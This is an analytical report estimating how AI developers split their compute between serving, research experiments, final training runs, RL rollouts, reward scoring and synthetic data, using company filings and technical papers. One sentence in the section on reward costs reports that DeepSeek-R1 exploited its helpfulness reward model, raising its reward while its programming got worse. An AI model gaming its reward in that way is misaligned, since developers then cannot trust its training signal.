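Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is more than it spent in the whole first half. Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus, reports that spending over nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. This implies a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, and subtracting the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, close to The Tribune's figure.

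Revenue gives a rough projection of the serving share. In the first half, serving customers cost 14.6% of revenue. At the same rate, third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion implies serving costs of about $2.5 billion, or 25% of compute spending. Serving would reach a third of compute spending only if it cost 19.5% of revenue.

Dollars became a less reliable guide to chips in this quarter. Anthropic spent $5 billion of the $9.9 billion on short-term capacity, which costs more per unit. Suppose the short-term chips cost twice as much per unit of computing power. The share of capacity used for serving would then depend on how Anthropic charged for it:

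| How serving's $2.5 billion was charged | Serving's share of capacity |
|---|---|
| At the short-term price | 17% |
| At the average price | 25% |
| At the long-term price | 34% |

The higher prices may also help explain why revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third. A year earlier it had been about $0.67.

### How good the press estimates were

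Before the prospectus, outsiders had to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute from news reports. Epoch AI used articles in The Information, which reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The margin implies that inference cost $2.7 billion, or 40% of the $6.8 billion spent on training and inference together.

The press-based total was fairly accurate, though about 7% too low. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). If the $2.7 billion figure for inference was right, serving accounted for 37% of the actual total.

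Combining the two sources and subtracting the first-half figures leaves an estimated $5.0 billion of compute for the second half of 2025, including about $1.7 billion, or 34%, for serving. Serving's share would then have fallen from 44% to 34% to 27% in successive half-years. The 34% figure is the least certain because it depends on a leaked gross margin. The earlier projection of a 50% margin on $4.7 billion of revenue would have put the full-year cost of serving at only $2.35 billion.

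According to another leak, reported by the writer Ed Zitron and quoted in OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud services in the first nine months of 2025. This is plausible because Anthropic's filed figures imply that it spent $4.4 billion on all compute in that period, and it also rented chips from Google. Zitron pointed out that the Amazon bill exceeded Anthropic's estimated revenue, but the bill also included research, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic lost money serving customers. Serving cost about 88% of revenue in the first half of 2025.

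### OpenAI's division

The best evidence on OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 is a set of documents that the company showed investors that September and journalists later saw. They included projections for the last quarter. From the press reports, Epoch AI took $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over those years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion. Research and training then come to $5 billion, and serving makes up 26% of the $6.8 billion total. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, serving's share would be 23%.

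Zitron also made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, but OpenAI has not filed them publicly. They are stronger evidence than the 2024 documents because they contain no projections. OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion, including $7.5 billion for cost of revenue and $19.18 billion for research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue and close to half of all OpenAI's costs. These figures are consistent, since $10.59 billion plus 81% of $7.5 billion is $16.7 billion, or 49% of $34 billion.

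These accounts require more assumptions than Anthropic's, because the headings above do not give a total for compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so a forecaster can treat its $10.59 billion as the minimum spent on research compute. Cost of revenue is then at most 41% of compute spending. If the remaining $8.6 billion of research and development spending also went on compute, the share would be 28%. The true figure is probably closer to 41%, since much of that $8.6 billion must have gone on staff.

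Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Free users might explain some of the difference, because ChatGPT has a great many of them and the 41% excludes any of their compute that OpenAI books outside the cost of revenue. An even split would require another $3.1 billion of serving. The accounts could include that amount, because $7.3 billion of costs falls outside both research and development and cost of revenue. However, if the whole $3.1 billion had gone to Microsoft, Microsoft would have received 58% of OpenAI's costs, not close to half. Much of the extra serving must therefore have run on other suppliers' chips if the split was even.

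Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on how each company accounts for sales of its models through cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, and counts all of the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI's high estimate puts the compute Microsoft used for these sales at about a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would raise OpenAI's serving share from 41% to 53%. Sales of Claude through cloud providers used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, which is already in Anthropic's accounts.

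### Checking the total against chips

Chip counts provide a separate check on total compute spending. Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could power at the end of 2025. It assumed that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia sold, and divided the power by what each type draws when installed. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second calculation, based on reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and hourly rental prices, gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

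A forecaster can also turn the calculation round and ask what hourly price would reconcile the chips with the bill. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate during the year, its average size was:

average fleet = (fleet at end − fleet at start) ÷ ln(fleet at end ÷ fleet at start)

For OpenAI, this gives about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year. Spending of $16.3 billion implies a price of $2.07 per chip-hour, close to normal rental prices. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates a rise from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and the filed total of $7.33 billion implies a price of only $1.48 per chip-hour.

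The low price for Anthropic could mean that the chip count is too high. Epoch AI based that count mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, and Anthropic's reported spending was less than half of OpenAI's. But the price could also be low because Anthropic rents many of its chips from Amazon and Google, which design their own and may charge less for them than for Nvidia's. Anthropic's fleet may also have grown mostly late in the year, in which case its average size was smaller and the true price higher.

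These checks support the size of the bills but not the split between serving and research, because the same chip can do either. They are most useful for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose parent companies provide their chips. For these labs, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent's fleet the lab receives. Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

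### Whether inference takes two-thirds of AI compute

Commentators often state that inference now takes about two-thirds of all AI compute, a claim that goes back to a forecast for 2026 by the consulting firm Deloitte. This seems to contradict both companies' accounts, but the forecast covers AI compute worldwide, including the many companies that run models but do not develop them.

Leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By then Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips added about 0.9 million. The five developers therefore used at most 44% of the combined total. Their true share of chips sold was lower, because the 6.1 million includes Google's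 own chips and the total does not. Their share of chips in operation was somewhat higher than their share of chips sold, because new chips take months to install.

Suppose the five developers have 40% of the world's compute and use 40% of it for serving. For inference to take two-thirds of the world's compute, everyone else would have to use about 84% of their compute for inference. That is high but plausible, since the remaining AI chips run advertising and recommendation systems, models that cloud companies sell, and software inside other businesses. Deloitte's forecast can therefore be right without applying to any frontier developer, so two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill is not a sound estimate of its serving costs.

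The word "inference" also causes some of the confusion, because it covers rollouts, synthetic data, evaluation and the staff's own coding agents as well as serving. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 34% of its compute spending for serving, including serving free users. Suppose half of the remaining 66% went to these internal uses of inference. This share is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published a figure. Inference would then have taken 67% of the total. A company with this split could truthfully report that two-thirds of its compute goes to inference and that two-thirds goes to research, because internal inference counts towards both.

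### How a shortage of chips affects the division

Anthropic cannot meet all customer demand, so its serving costs understate how much compute customers would have bought. If customers had wanted 50% more compute than they received in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic had rented extra chips to supply it at the same cost per unit, serving paying customers would have made up 35% of spending instead of 27%.

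Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so it cannot expand quickly. When demand surges, it can take chips from research, serve customers more efficiently or pay more for short-term capacity. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving, so moving chips out of research would probably have raised revenue immediately. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use. The low serving share is therefore partly a choice, which the company could reverse.

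Greater efficiency has also reduced serving's share of compute. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency. If the whole cut had come from efficiency, customers would have had to run 1.7 times as many tasks to use the same amount of compute.

More chips would not necessarily raise the serving share, because the quick reuse of chips freed from OpenAI's Astra work suggests that research is short of compute too. Forecasters should therefore not assume that Anthropic's share will stay at 27%. A range of 25% to 50% covers the central estimates for both companies since 2024, and the top of that range is the safer assumption for a developer with many free users or large new deliveries of chips intended for serving customers.

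## Separating final training runs from experiments

If serving takes a quarter to a half of a leading developer's compute, research takes the rest. Company accounts rarely show how research compute was split between the final training runs of released models and experiments, so outsiders have to estimate the compute used in the final runs and subtract it from the research total.

### Estimating the share from accounts

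Denain and Wu made this estimate for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Take about a year of spending on research compute from the accounts.
2. List the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later, since developers pay for training some months before a release. For Z.ai, spending from July 2024 to June 2025 goes with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.
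3. Estimate the FLOP in each model's final run and convert them to dollars. If several released models share the same pre-training, count it once.
4. Draw utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP at random many times to get a median and an interval.

| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
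| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Once serving is included, final runs took only about 7% of everything OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

Z.ai's figure covers the compute it rented for research but not the hardware it owned, so the true share for final runs may be lower. The method also leaves out any models that the companies sold to customers without a public release, and counting those would raise the share.

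### How much depends on one model

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax has not published enough to determine the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and developers tend to spend more on training their most commercially important models.

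Without the Hailuo family, final training runs make up 12.2% of research compute (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), or about $17 million. Including Hailuo 02 raises the share to 16% at the low end of its range and 48% at the high end. The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the research total still includes experiments on Hailuo. If those experiments took a third of the total, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

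OpenAI's figure depends just as heavily on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for final runs. OpenAI probably finished the run in September 2024 and released the model the following February. If OpenAI had waited until April to release it, GPT-4.5 would have fallen outside the period, and the estimate of final runs' share of compute spending would have been about 2%.

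The choice of a one-quarter lag matters much less than which large models fall inside the period. OpenAI's research compute spending was growing by about 16% a quarter, so if the list of models stayed the same, the share would be about 8% with no lag and about 11% with a two-quarter lag. Forecasters should average over several years where the accounts allow it, so that the result depends less on which models are included.

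### What the remainder contains

The rest of the money paid for synthetic data and experiments, from small tests to rehearsals and models that the companies never released. None of the three companies breaks this down. The most detailed public record comes from Kyutai, a French laboratory that shared its logs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, divided its roughly 3 million GPU-hours as follows:

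| Use | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned ideas | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 4% |
| Final runs | under 4% |

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to measure its effect. Kyutai ran most of its ablations after training the final model, to support the claims in its technical paper. The ablations took about three times as much compute as the final runs.

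Most experiments are small, but a few large ones use most of the compute. Leaving out the language model underlying Kyutai's Moshi, 13% of the runs took 89% of the GPU-hours. Kyutai logged 1,472 failed runs, only four of which used more than a GPU-year. The number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much compute they use.

### Why dollars overstate the experiments' share of FLOP

These shares measure spending or chip time. Experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs, so they do less arithmetic per dollar. If their utilisation is half as high, final runs account for 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. Final runs would make up half of OpenAI's research FLOP if utilisation in experiments were about a ninth of that in final runs.

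### Developers that count directly

Open developers can add up the compute recorded in their own logs, so they don't have to guess at utilisation or prices. The earliest detailed count covers BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that more than a thousand researchers built in a year-long project ending in 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, found that the final run took 1.08 million of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours. A trial model with 104 billion parameters used more than a third of the energy spent outside the final run.

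The Allen Institute for AI has published two counts for its OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. The institute used 813 development runs for these models to stabilise training, test data mixtures and search for good settings. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, which has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, some trained to reason at length.

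| Project | Final runs' share of GPU-hours | Final runs' share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 31% | 37% |
| Earlier OLMo models | 59% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 19% |
| Moshi | under 4% | not measured separately |

The 2026 paper understates the change between the two OLMo counts. It gives the earlier development share as about 50% of total compute, but development had used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total. Measured in GPU-hours, development's share rose from 41% to 82%.

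The rise happened mainly because Olmo 3 went through more stages of training, each with its own settings and data to test. Experiments took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pre-training and over 91% in every later stage. Pre-training experiments can be much smaller than the final run, whereas the final runs in later stages are themselves small, so a developer has enough compute to try many versions.

The share of compute that goes to final training also depends on how new the kind of system is. That share was 15.5% for Moshi's language model, a well-understood kind of system, but at most 3.9% in any stage of the main speech model. Researchers knew little about how to build such a model and had to test many ideas at large scale. Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its logs include exploratory work that an established team would have done in earlier projects.

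Some of the differences come from bookkeeping:

- **Project boundaries.** A company's accounts include research on distant ideas and on models it later cancels. A project log usually omits both.
- **Data generation.** The Olmo 3 shares exclude 4.9 million GPU-hours of synthetic data generation on a different type of chip. Including it would lower the final runs' share of energy from 19% to 16%.
- **The meaning of "final".** The 2025 OLMo count treats six unreleased models as final runs. Moving them to development would lower the final share of energy from 67% to 60%.
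- **Different chips.** Much of the work before BLOOM's final run used older V100 chips, while the final run used A100s, which have about 2.5 times the peak speed. Weighting the hours by peak speed raises the final run's share from 31% to about half.

Morrison and colleagues note that Olmo 3's development share of 82% falls within the three companies' range of 77% to 90%. Because the figures include different things, the close match is partly luck. Olmo 3's measured hours are still valuable evidence that experiments can use most of the compute even in a single project, though the earlier OLMo models show that they do not always do so.

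### Whether followers can copy a leader cheaply

If most research compute goes to experiments, a competitor that learns the results could avoid much of the cost. In the extreme case, a competitor that needed no experiments could have reproduced OpenAI's models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. That would still have been $480 million, more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research compute. Waiting would lower the cost further, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability.

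Denain and Wu predict from this argument that followers should devote a larger share of research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share. There is also other evidence that it learned from a leader, as Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude as training material. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and does not clearly fit. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

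MiniMax is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its high share comes from a video model and exchanges with Claude would help mainly with language models. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they cannot settle the question.

The share of compute used for final runs is also an indirect test of whether copying saves compute. A follower that saves compute by copying can use it for more experiments of its own, which would keep the share low. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same ability, but the accounts do not provide those figures.

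Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with much less training compute. Training on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation, also seems to cut compute several-fold. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 73% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 80% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%, so there are limits to how far a developer can shrink a model this way.

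The article concludes that these savings probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. A follower that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it. The author admits that the evidence is limited. Copying seems to narrow the gap, but the final-run shares are little help in estimating how much.

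### From a final run to a development cost

Dividing the cost of final runs by their share of research compute gives the total cost of research compute. By this method, research compute costs about 10 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 8 times at Z.ai and 4 times at MiniMax. For Olmo 3 the multiple is 5.6 in GPU-hours, and for Moshi it is more than 25. If all we know is that a company's final runs cost $50 million in a year, we could reasonably estimate that its research compute cost $200 million to $500 million.

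These multiples apply to everything a developer trains over a period, so they can badly overstate the compute needed to add one more model. Kyutai needed a second speech model to generate training data and based it on the main one. Final runs took 8 to 11% of the compute for each stage of the second model, compared with 1 to 4% for the main model, because much of the research was already done. Since the original experiments contributed to both models, any division of their compute between the two is partly arbitrary.

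Comparing only final training runs can also suggest that development compute fell when it rose. GPT-5, for example, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop but less for its final run.

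## Dividing a model's compute by stage, data, rewards and evaluation

A final training run has several stages, some of which consist mostly of inference. Company accounts do not break compute down by stage, but some developers publish the chip-hours for each one. A forecaster can use these figures to work out RL's share of training compute, and so how much further a developer can increase RL before it makes up most of the total.

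### A log for one model family

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1* together cover a base model and the reasoning models DeepSeek built on it. Both report compute in H800 GPU hours, so their figures can go into one table.

| Stage | H800-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | 90.8% |
| V3 context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | 4.1% |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
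| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.4% |
| Making fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.4% |
| Total | 2,935,000 | 100% |

V3 and R1 share a base model, so its pre-training appears only once. Adding the full compute totals for the two models would count 2.8 million GPU-hours twice.

The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training understate the compute behind it, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an R1-series model and did not count the hours spent training that model. The R1 figures also leave out preparatory experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips.

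R1-Zero and R1 together took 142,000 GPU-hours to train, or 5.3% as many as V3's pre-training. R1 alone took 1.5% as many. Whether to include R1-Zero is debatable, because DeepSeek used its answers to make R1's first training examples but also trained it as an experiment in using RL alone.

RL's lower utilisation makes its share of FLOP smaller than its share of chip-hours. If utilisation is 35% for pre-training and 10% for RL, both within the ranges that Epoch AI assumes, the 5.3% becomes 1.5%. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, states that post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours (1.6%) but only 3.6 × 10²⁰ of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP (0.6%). A developer that lacks utilisation measurements for a large model can use those from a small one. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation at each stage of their small Thomson model and applied the values to the large one.

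Logs of compute by stage also tend to leave out failed attempts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. *LeAct* (2026), which trains language models to play poker and other games, reports about 1,500 chip-hours for the experiments in the paper and about 5,000 for the whole project.

### How RL's share has grown

DeepSeek's next major report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), shows a clear increase in post-training compute. It lists too little post-training compute as one of three weaknesses of open models, and puts DeepSeek's own post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If that cost means the original 2.664 million GPU hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU hours, or 1.8 times the total for the R1 rows above.

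*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Some stages used only part of the cluster, so chip-hours are a better measure than calendar time. Multiplying the chips each stage used by its running time gives about 1.04 million chip-hours for the base model. The team later continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That continuation alone took 113,000 chip-hours, or 11% of the base model's total.

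xAI went further with Grok 4. The company said it used ten times as much compute on RL as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* adds that the RL ran "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. This phrase could refer to FLOP, chip-hours or simply the number of chips. If RL and pre-training took equal chip-hours, and RL had a third of the utilisation, RL accounted for a quarter of the FLOP.

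Cursor, which makes coding tools, has made the strongest claim. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the company as saying it used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. Cursor had scaled up RL 20-fold from Composer 1, which used the same base model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, RL for Composer 1 used at least 5% as much compute as pre-training. The evidence is secondhand, and the comparison depends on the size of the base model, since RL needs less compute to exceed a small pre-training run.

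| Model | Post-training relative to pre-training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 5.5% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | At least 11% | Chip-hours |
| EngGPT2 | 1.7% | Chip-hours |
| Grok 4, RL only | Perhaps about 100% | Unclear |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Compute, unspecified |

EngGPT2 is an exception to this increase. It is hard to tell how large the increase has been at the leading developers, because the two highest figures are the least well documented. For a new frontier model with no published split, anything from 10% to 100% of pre-training compute is plausible.

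Projects that start from another developer's model need to be compared separately, because their logs omit the original pre-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* attributes 66% of its 53,000 chip-hours to continued pre-training, 32% to fine-tuning on example answers and 1.4% to RL. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, RL took 84% of the chip-hours, because the other stages used only 327. Neither RL percentage is a share of all the compute behind the finished model.

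### Inside one RL step

The three main parts of an RL step are generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model. The system also has to calculate each rollout's probability under the old model and the reference model, and send the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts.

Generation usually takes most of the compute in RL. Ettinger and colleagues used about 5 times as much compute for inference as for training in their 32-billion-parameter RL runs, and about 14 times in their 7-billion-parameter ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a job that used 4,096 chips for inference and 768 for updates. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports how long each part took for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

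| RL run | Generation | Everything else | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32B | 83% | 17% | Compute |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 93% | 7% | Compute |
| MAI-Thinking-1, largest job | 84% | 16% | Chips |
| CantoneseLLM 8B, first stage | 37% | 63% | Time |
| CantoneseLLM 8B, second stage | 81% | 19% | Time |
| CantoneseLLM 30B, first stage | 23% | 77% | Time |
| CantoneseLLM 30B, second stage | 87% | 13% | Time |

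The first two rows include only inference and updates. In the third, the inference chips may also do some of the scoring.

The split differed greatly between the two CantoneseLLM stages. In the first stage, a step of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 64 seconds, including 24 for generation. In the second, it took 462 seconds, including 373 for generation. Generation took about 16 times as long in the second stage, while the rest of the step took about twice as long.

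Long answers have this effect because a model writes one token at a time, while a training update can process a whole answer at once. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens, so an answer of average length took more than 14,000 sequential steps to write.

A few very long rollouts make this worse. In CantoneseLLM's larger model, rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. At a constant speed, a rollout that long takes 4.4 times as long as the average one. As the shorter rollouts finish, the chips keep reading the same parameters for only the handful that remain. *DeepSeek-V4* describes these small leftover batches as usual in RL. With DeepSeek's new software for mixture-of-experts models, ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and workloads such as RL rollouts ran up to 1.96 times as fast.

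Developers can also avoid waiting for the slowest answers by letting some chips keep generating while others update the model, as Microsoft AI does in its large runs. The drawback is that some answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

Chip counts give a rough idea of how inefficient generation is. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation should be a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns from every token. Microsoft AI's largest job used 5.3 times as many chips for generation as for updates, which would mean each inference chip did about a sixteenth as much useful arithmetic as each training chip. The true gap is smaller because the model does not learn from every rollout.

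Microsoft AI filters problems by pass rate in two rounds. The system first generates 16 rollouts for a problem and drops the problem if the pass rate is outside a set range. Otherwise it generates another 128 and checks the pass rate again. If three out of four problems fail the first check and the fourth passes both, the system generates 3 × 16 + 144 = 192 rollouts for each problem it uses, compared with 576 if it generated all 144 for every problem. The 48 rollouts from the dropped problems, a quarter of the 192, are not used in any update.

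### What rewards cost

Scoring takes anywhere from almost no compute to half of the chips, depending on who or what checks the answer. An exact checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. In CantoneseLLM's first RL stage, calculating rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 0.07 seconds a step.

Running code takes longer, but it mostly uses ordinary processors. DeepSeek's RL system runs the model's programs in a separate module that does not need a model in the AI chips' memory. The module is slow, so DeepSeek runs it while the system generates answers and scores others, which hides most of the delay. Running the code therefore adds little to the logged chip-hours, although the developer still has to pay for the processors.

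Using a model to score answers adds to the compute used in training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model without known answers. Scoring by majority vote took 0.4 seconds of a 37.7-second training step. A more elaborate score, which the model itself had to calculate, took 19.2 seconds of a 59.1-second step, or about a third.

A separate judge often needs its own chips. The runs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) used one chip for scoring and one or two for the rest of training. In *RLPE* (2026), two chips updated the model, one generated rollouts and two ran the model used for grading. *DeepTrans* (2025) trained a translation model on 16 chips, eight of which ran DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Scoring used 33% to 50% of the chips in these projects. That share is probably lower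 for a frontier model, because the projects were small and their judges were about as large as the model being trained, or larger.

The example in the next table is a model with 37 billion active parameters that writes a 10,000-token answer. Generating the answer takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and learning from it takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵, a total of 3.0 × 10¹⁵. The judge is the same size as the model. The code row assumes 50 seconds on one processor core that does 10¹⁰ operations per second.

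| Reward | FLOP | Relative to generation and update |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the final answer with a known one | Negligible | About 0% |
| Running the model's code on tests | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.02% |
| Judge reads a 500-token summary, writes 500 tokens | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 2.5% |
| Judge reads the whole answer, writes 1,000 tokens | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 27% |
| Judge reads the whole answer, writes 10,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |

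The judge's chip-hours depend mainly on how much it writes, since a chip can read thousands of tokens at once. The judge in the last row would need about as much chip time as generating the answer. The judge's share of compute also depends on the size of the model being trained. If that model had only 7 billion parameters and the judge still had 37 billion, the judge in the fourth row would take 1.5 times as much compute as generation and the update together.

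Some developers call the judge several times for each rollout. For instruction-following tasks, Microsoft AI has a judge decide separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and averages several passes. *RubricEM* (2026) instead scores all the criteria together, so the judge does not have to reread a long record of the agent's work for each one. It estimates that this made the judge 60–70% cheaper than in an earlier system. Developers can also run the most important checks first. Microsoft AI gives an unsafe answer the lowest possible reward and does not grade its quality.

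RubricEM ran its judge on another company's chips. Each batch needed 32 calls to write criteria and 256 to score the agent's work. RubricEM logged 10,368 chip-hours, which include time spent waiting for the judge but not the judge's own compute. After a week, the team halved the number of chips it reserved because the judge could not keep up.

Exact checkers work only for some tasks, so developers cannot always use the reward that takes the least compute. Of about 146,000 problems in R1's main RL categories, 66,000 were general requests that needed a reward model. R1's developers found that the model learned to exploit the reward model for helpfulness, so its reward kept rising while its programming results got worse. As developers extend RL to tasks without a checkable answer, scoring will probably take a larger share of compute.

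### What synthetic data costs

The compute needed for synthetic data depends on the size of the generator and on how much of its output the developer keeps:

FLOP per kept token = (2 × G + F) ÷ k

G is the generator's active parameter count, F is the FLOP used to filter each generated token, and k is the share of tokens kept. Training on a token takes 6 × N FLOP per epoch, where N is the active parameter count of the model being trained.

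| Case | Making a kept token | Training on it once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and model both 37 billion, everything kept | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.33 |
| Same, but a quarter kept | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 |
| Same, and a 37-billion-parameter judge reads every token | 5.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 |
| 37-billion-parameter generator, 1.5-billion-parameter model, everything kept | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁹ | 8.2 |

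Generating synthetic data can therefore take less compute than training on it, or several times more. The ratio of generation compute to training compute rises when developers filter the data strictly or train a small student model, and falls when they train for several epochs.

To create training data for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. Creating the data took 5,000 H800-hours, or one hour for about every 860,000 tokens kept. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per H800-hour, that is $2.32 per million kept tokens.

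If the generator had 37 billion active parameters, generating the kept tokens took about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.8% of what the chips could have done in that time. Generating answers that were later discarded probably used some of the rest. At 5% utilisation, the chips would have produced 12 billion tokens in the same hours, or nearly three for each one kept.

DeepSeek trained on this data for two or three epochs. For R1 itself, that takes 1.9 to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,500 to 2,300 chip-hours at 35% utilisation. Making the data therefore took two to three times as many chip-hours as training on it, although generating the tokens that were kept took at most a sixth as many FLOP as the training. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the same data, so the compute used to make it is best counted once for all seven models.

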